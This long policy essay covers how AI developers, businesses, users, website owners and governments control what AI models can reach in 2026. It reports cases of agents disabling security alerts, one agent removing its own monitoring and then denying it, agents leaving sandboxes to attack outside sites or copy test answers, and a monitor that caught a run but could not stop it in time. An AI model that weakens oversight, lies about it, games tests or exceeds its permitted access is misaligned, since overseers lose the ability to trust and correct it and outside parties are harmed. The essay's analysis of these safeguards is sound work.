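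An anonymous OpenAI security engineer made a similar point in September, after many people had told him to just unplug the models. He said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments where models train, and that those environments need many tools and resources. Behind an air gap, someone would have to bring in every new piece of software by hand. Researchers would also lose their online documentation and AI assistants, unless the company installed copies inside.

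Adler's objection is strong against a full air gap but much weaker against what OpenAI did. OpenAI cut the models off from the web but let its researchers keep their remote access. This avoids most of the burden Adler described, but OpenAI has to defend the connections that remain.

His point about a company acting alone also depends on what its competitors do. OpenAI announced its decision two weeks after Anthropic's. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, an open letter with 499 signatures asked all organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to disconnect them by default, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If every developer complied, none would fall behind its rivals by disconnecting its models.

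The letter goes further than either company because it also covers deployed models. That could affect products customers already use, although a default allows exceptions. For models that stay connected, the signatories want developers to account for the model's unpredictable behaviour when setting its permissions. They also propose an international body to set standards for containing such models, and want organisations to record and publish failures. Without those records, outsiders have little way to check a company's claim that its sandbox is sealed.

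### Why the companies did not rely on monitoring

A company could instead leave its research systems connected to the web and stop any agent that misbehaves. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in August, using roughly 20% as much computing power as it took to run the monitored models. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were supposed to pause the run.

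In September the alert arrived within about 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it about three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as intended and staff were unsure whether to end the experiment, so the agent continued for about two and a half hours, according to ynet. That was roughly five times the limit OpenAI had set in August.

In early October, after training had resumed, two agents doing programming work inside OpenAI interfered with monitoring. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitoring and then denied doing so. OpenAI concluded that both had treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards.

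These cases are a good reason to block connections in advance, because a working block doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. They are also a reason to keep agents away from the settings that control the block. Offline agents still need monitoring because they may damage the company's own network, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### What research loses offline

Saved copies of web pages go out of date. A model that practises on pages saved in October gets no practice with the new checkout a shop adds in December. This probably matters little for general skills such as comparing prices, but it matters more for tasks that depend on recent news. Saved copies also leave out much of what makes real sites difficult, such as pages that change while someone is using them.

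More seriously, missing pages could encourage the escapes that an offline web is meant to prevent. An agent gets stuck if the answer to its task isn't in the store, and many of the 2026 incidents began with a stuck agent. The September agent started trying other search engines when its own search tool didn't provide the answer. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

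Security tests may also become less informative offline. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, argues that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. If a test understates what a model can do, a company could release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

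That is a reasonable concern, but much depends on whether access is actually controlled, and Lahav's company built the tests that put Claude online by mistake. A detailed simulation could provide much of the realism without exposing real companies, though it is expensive to build. Unlike the live web, it can also give every model exactly the same pages, with no leaked answers to find. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of its sandbox and copied answers to a test from GitHub.

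Models may also notice that a website is fake and behave better than they would on a real one, which is partly why Google tries to make its simulated sites convincing. Mistaking a real website for a fake one could be more dangerous. A model that has practised only on copies has good reason to assume that any website is a copy. Some Claude models kept describing real companies' systems as part of a simulation while attacking them. Nobody appears to have tested whether offline training makes this mistake more common.

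Clear instructions may reduce the danger. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, as happened in Irregular's tests, the second sentence becomes false, but the first still forbids the model to use the connection.

Disconnection also slows research. OpenAI wrote in August that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety research to safer environments first, and many workloads involving its new Astra models had yet to be moved. The two-week and 11-day pauses totalled 25 days, though they did not stop all of the company's training. OpenAI also tested its defences with attacking agents, which processed hundreds of billions of tokens, and has reserved more computing power to continue such tests.

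### What would bring access back

OpenAI intends to keep training offline until its safeguards are good enough to justify wider access. It bases the decision on the state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, and it wants to be able to prevent unauthorised access at any time. It has not said which test results would be good enough or when it expects them. Outsiders could not easily check the decision, since OpenAI's own agents look for the weaknesses and its own staff judge the results.

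In August, when Anthropic still allowed exceptions for outside security tests, it set a condition that was closer to testable. Before an unreleased model could go online, Anthropic and the tester would have to determine whether they could "reliably detect and halt" runs that exceeded their permitted scope. OpenAI's September run would not have met that condition, because the company detected the problem within minutes but took hours to stop the agent.

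## Who decides what an AI system may reach

OpenAI and Anthropic could decide on their own to take much of their research offline, because they run both the models and many of the computers around them. Once a model is part of a product, several parties share control over what it can reach. The developer runs the model, a business attaches tools to it, a user connects accounts, and website owners decide what visitors can do on their sites. Rescorla calls the parties in such systems "mutually suspicious", because if any one of them misbehaves, the whole system can too. Governments can also intervene.

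| Who decides | What they can switch off | What they can't switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, a customer's account, help with certain subjects | Tools in a customer's own software, weights it has already published |
| Business that builds on the model | Any tool it has attached, or its whole product | The developer's safeguards |
| User | The accounts, files and cards they have connected | Actions the agent has already taken |
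| Website owner | Pages, forms and logins on the site | Agents that look like ordinary visitors, unless it blocks people too |
| State | A hosted model, if it has power over the developer | Copies of published weights that people already have |

### What the developer can stop

A developer can check every request to a model that runs on its own servers. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. The same happens if someone seems to be copying the model's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch announcement, says Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began keeping all business traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests.

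A classifier works from the text of a request, which often doesn't show why someone sent it. A security specialist checking a company's network may ask the same question as a criminal who wants to break in. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, which helps only if it judges the accounts correctly.

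A developer can also interrupt a task already under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business uses the model through the API, the task stops. A business whose agent pays suppliers' bills would then need software to work out which payments had gone through before the stop.

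### Businesses, users and website owners

The business has the most direct control over tools. If it removes the payment tool from its agent, the agent can't use it, whatever the model writes. But a single general tool can restore much of the access the business chose to withhold. Rescorla points out that some tools can run any command on a computer with all the user's rights, which makes it very difficult to judge whether the tool is safe. If a business removes the email tool but leaves a command tool like this in place, the agent may still be able to send email.

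Users can disconnect an account at any time, but to cut off access completely they have to remember every connection they have opened to it. They usually can't change the model, its safeguards or the tools a company chose for them.

Website owners have the least information. They can require a login, limit how many requests a visitor makes, or delete what an agent has posted. PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, but only after real computers had run it. Blocking agents by name doesn't stop agents that identify themselves as ordinary browsers. A shop that blocks everything suspicious may also turn away customers who sent an AI assistant to buy something.

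### When a government switched a model off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model without some safeguards, to a small group. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

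Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

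On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that allowed the model's release to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to several conditions, including that it proactively detect and address security risks.

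It is hard to say whether the order was justified. The claim that the finding was minor comes from the company that had lost its product, and Anthropic says the government described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

The case shows that a state can act quickly but imprecisely against a hosted model. The order concerned foreign nationals, but American customers lost the model too because nobody had built a way to block only foreign users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A business that depends on one hosted model should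 also plan for losing it suddenly.

### One model, several versions

Developers once had two main choices, to keep a model private or to publish it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described a third, in which people use an AI system without receiving a copy. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the system and prevent them from removing the restrictions by modifying it or working out how it was built. Shevlane argued that this works best through a cloud service, where the software never leaves the developer's computers.

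By 2026 developers were using this arrangement to give different customers different safeguards on essentially the same model. The table shows how the companies offered, or planned to offer, five versions when they announced them.

| Version | Who could use it | What the developer relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Cybersecurity safeguards |
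| Fable 5 for biology (planned) | A small number of life science researchers | Biology and chemistry safeguards, with those for cybersecurity still on |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Defenders vetted by OpenAI | Some limits on cybersecurity work |
| GPT-6 Astra with full cyber functions | A small group of testers | Limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

Less-restricted versions for vetted customers address a complaint from cyber defenders, many of whom had found that leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Matching the safeguards to the customer also lets a biologist get help with biology but not with attacking computers.

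OpenAI restricted Astra because it was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI says such a model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version was supposed to refuse such work. In tests where people tried to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers and account monitoring are meant to catch some of the rest.

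OpenAI gave the full version of its model to the US government and to organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). It declined to name the organisations. It planned to add more users through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident that the model's limits were right.

Staged access relies heavily on the developer's judgement. OpenAI decides which customers count as trusted, and Fortune reports that the company also regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. It may still choose well, but outsiders can't check because they haven't seen the list of customers. Each new customer also adds a place where attackers could steal an access key, as several did in 2026.

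The developer also judges whether its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest tasks from the exercise behind the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets in the systems around them. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported its own simulation, in which Astra completed unrequested attacks on outside targets more often than Sol. Both results can be right, because the two tests used different scenarios. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's results would have been much too reassured.

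### Two separate dials

Staged access controls who can use a model. It doesn't settle what the model can reach, which is a separate decision.

How many people can use a model is separate from what the model can reach. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, almost anyone could use it, but it couldn't look anything up or change anything online. In the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, only a few government testers were using the model, but it had access to the live internet.

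Restricting who can use a model mainly protects against people with bad intentions. It does much less to stop a model from going beyond its task without being told to, and it may even mean that the fewest people are watching the less restricted versions. Astra's safeguards were supposed to cover both dangers, and OpenAI notes that the risk of a model going beyond its task exists inside the company as well as after release.

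Developers can limit a model's internet access to make up for weaker safeguards. For example, Anthropic requires outside testers to keep security tests offline by default when they use models with weakened safeguards. The rule does not apply to customers who use a fully safeguarded model such as Fable 5.

This scheme is harder to apply to organisations that use Mythos 5 to defend real networks. Anthropic acknowledged that these organisations also run the model without cybersecurity safeguards, and at the end of August it was still preparing rules for them. A company could have the model examine a copy of its code in a sealed sandbox, but the model can't check a live network without being connected to it. The company could still allow connections only to its own machines.

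### Models that nobody can recall

A developer gives up control over a model when it releases the weights. The developer can take the file off its own website, but it can't delete the copies people have downloaded. The owner of each copy chooses which tools the model can use, and no provider sees what the model does on a private computer.

The owner also controls any safeguards inside the model. Training a leading model from scratch costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but Rescorla notes that adjusting a finished one is relatively cheap, so an owner can train the model to stop refusing requests. A classifier that the publisher supplies alongside the weights has no effect if the owner doesn't run it.

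The most capable models are still closed, so the danger depends partly on how far open models lag behind them. Estimates of that lag, made in 2026, range from about four to seven months.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
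| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The institute's range comes from two kinds of test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. Catching up apparently takes longer for carrying out a long attack than for finding a single flaw.

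The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

A four-month gap can also be larger than it sounds. Epoch AI calculated that the average gap in May was eight points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

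The lag between closed and open-weight models limits what staged access can achieve. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest functions in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone could download a comparable model by about April 2027, though it could take longer because the recent jumps in closed models were unusually large. Keeping Astra's functions to a small group mostly gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how many flaws they fix before a comparable open-weight model is released. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI similarly warned that defenders have little time to prepare.

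### Should developers publish weights?

Open-weight models have advantages for their users. A hospital can process patients' records on its own machines without sending them to an AI company. Nobody outside the hospital can switch the model off, whereas Fable 5 was switched off for all its customers in June. Rescorla considers open-weight models from trusted developers essential, partly because anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust its provider with their data and with the accuracy of the answers.

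Open-weight models can help with defence too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A defender with its own model also doesn't have to apply for a vetted version or rely on a classifier to detect an emergency.

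Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. The ARTEX attacks of 2026, which mostly ran on cheap Chinese models, support his argument. Hugging Face, which has many skilled engineers, isn't typical of the organisations those attackers hit.

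He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which would still allow developers to publish many models. The difficulty is deciding which capabilities are dangerous before releasing a model, because the developer can't take it back afterward. A developer should assume that people will remove the safeguards and attach every tool they can find, and should test the model that way. Tests with the safeguards on are of little use for judging a model whose owner can turn them off.

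The developers who can most safely publish a model's weights are those whose model is clearly behind the leading closed models and who have the means to test it without safeguards. By the time an open-weight model is ready, closed models of similar ability have usually been in use for several months, and their developers may have published evidence of how people misused them. A developer who openly released the most capable model in the world would have no such evidence to learn from.

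One developer's caution has a limited effect, because users can choose another model. Rescorla notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule would not stop their release. That leaves more work for the people who run the systems an agent might attack, and for the law, which can punish misuse even when nobody can prevent it. Rescorla thinks policy on open-weight models must focus on the harm that follows from misuse.

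### What lawmakers count as a loss of control

Laws on advanced AI partly address systems that act outside their limits. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues, California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control as a systemic risk that the companies covered must assess and reduce.

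How much this matters for access depends on how "loss of control" is defined, and definitions differ a lot. A 2025 bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply the term to any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That would cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Read literally, it could also cover the Claude model that submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it.

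The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control much more narrowly, as cases where people have no clear path to regaining it. None of the 2026 incidents would clearly qualify, because the companies could end the runs. The European Code doesn't necessarily require the loss to be permanent.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm but less economic damage than the threshold American agencies use to identify a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. Based on the known damage, the 2026 break-ins would probably count as deviations.

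A good reporting rule would include break-ins that did little damage, because they can reveal an open connection that a more capable model might use later. But if every failed web request counts, regulators will receive far more reports than they can read. The rule could avoid this by requiring a report only when a system gets into an outside computer or account without permission, whether or not anyone was harmed.

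The US government relied more on voluntary cooperation to review models before release. After a June executive order on advanced AI, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance national security capabilities, and to the models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials promptly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards. According to The Next Web, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

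In August, some members of Congress were also preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. A legal power to order such a withdrawal would not stop a copy running on somebody's own computer.

### The gap around internal use

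Checks before release come too late to prevent harm a model does while its developer is using it internally. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. More than a year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that rules for this kind of internal use appeared to be missing.

A 2025 review of more than 20 American and European laws and proposals found that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use. But a company could still argue for the narrower meaning until a court or regulator rejected it. SB 53, which California passed later that year, partly clarified the question by covering catastrophic risks from internal use.

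The basic argument for closing the gap is that the most capable systems exist first inside companies, where they may have fewer safeguards and more access, including to the software that trains the next model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues also expect competition to make the problem worse. A company whose AI speeds up its own research might keep its best model private to stay ahead, and a check that applies only at release would not cover a model that is never released.

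Other industries don't wait until a product is on sale. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues found that the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides include risk assessments and limits on who may use them inside an organisation. They want something similar for advanced AI:

- tests before internal use for signs that a system is secretly pursuing its own aims
- different levels of access for staff, depending on what their work requires
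- a team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee its decisions
- confidential reports to government agencies on what internal systems can do and how the company protects them
- joint emergency plans with governments

The drawbacks could be considerable. Researchers run many experiments, and waiting for official approval of each one would slow all their work, including safety work. A detailed list of what internal agents can reach would also be useful to a spy or a competitor. The June order against Fable 5 gives companies a reason to doubt that officials would explain their decisions or limit them to the actual problem. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues try to limit the burden by including only highly advanced systems and sharing the most sensitive information only with selected people.

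Companies can also argue that they are already restricting access. In August OpenAI restricted network and tool access for work on its more capable models, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later took more of their research offline. These steps were substantial, but OpenAI's agent still reached an outside chatbot in September. The companies chose the measures themselves and could relax them if a competitor got ahead.

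The case for making companies report what their AI systems can reach is stronger than the case for requiring approval in advance. A company that secures its agents properly already needs to know which networks, accounts and outside services they can use, so giving a regulator that information in confidence should add fairly little work. The regulator could then ask why a system needs a particular connection without approving every experiment. An approval rule would need much more expertise in government, and it would make sense to limit it to the riskiest combinations, such as a highly capable model with weakened safeguards and a route to the live internet.

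Better supervision inside OpenAI could also help. A single group responsible for every internal agent's access would have had a better chance of connecting the warning signs in May with the outage in July before the agents reached Hugging Face.
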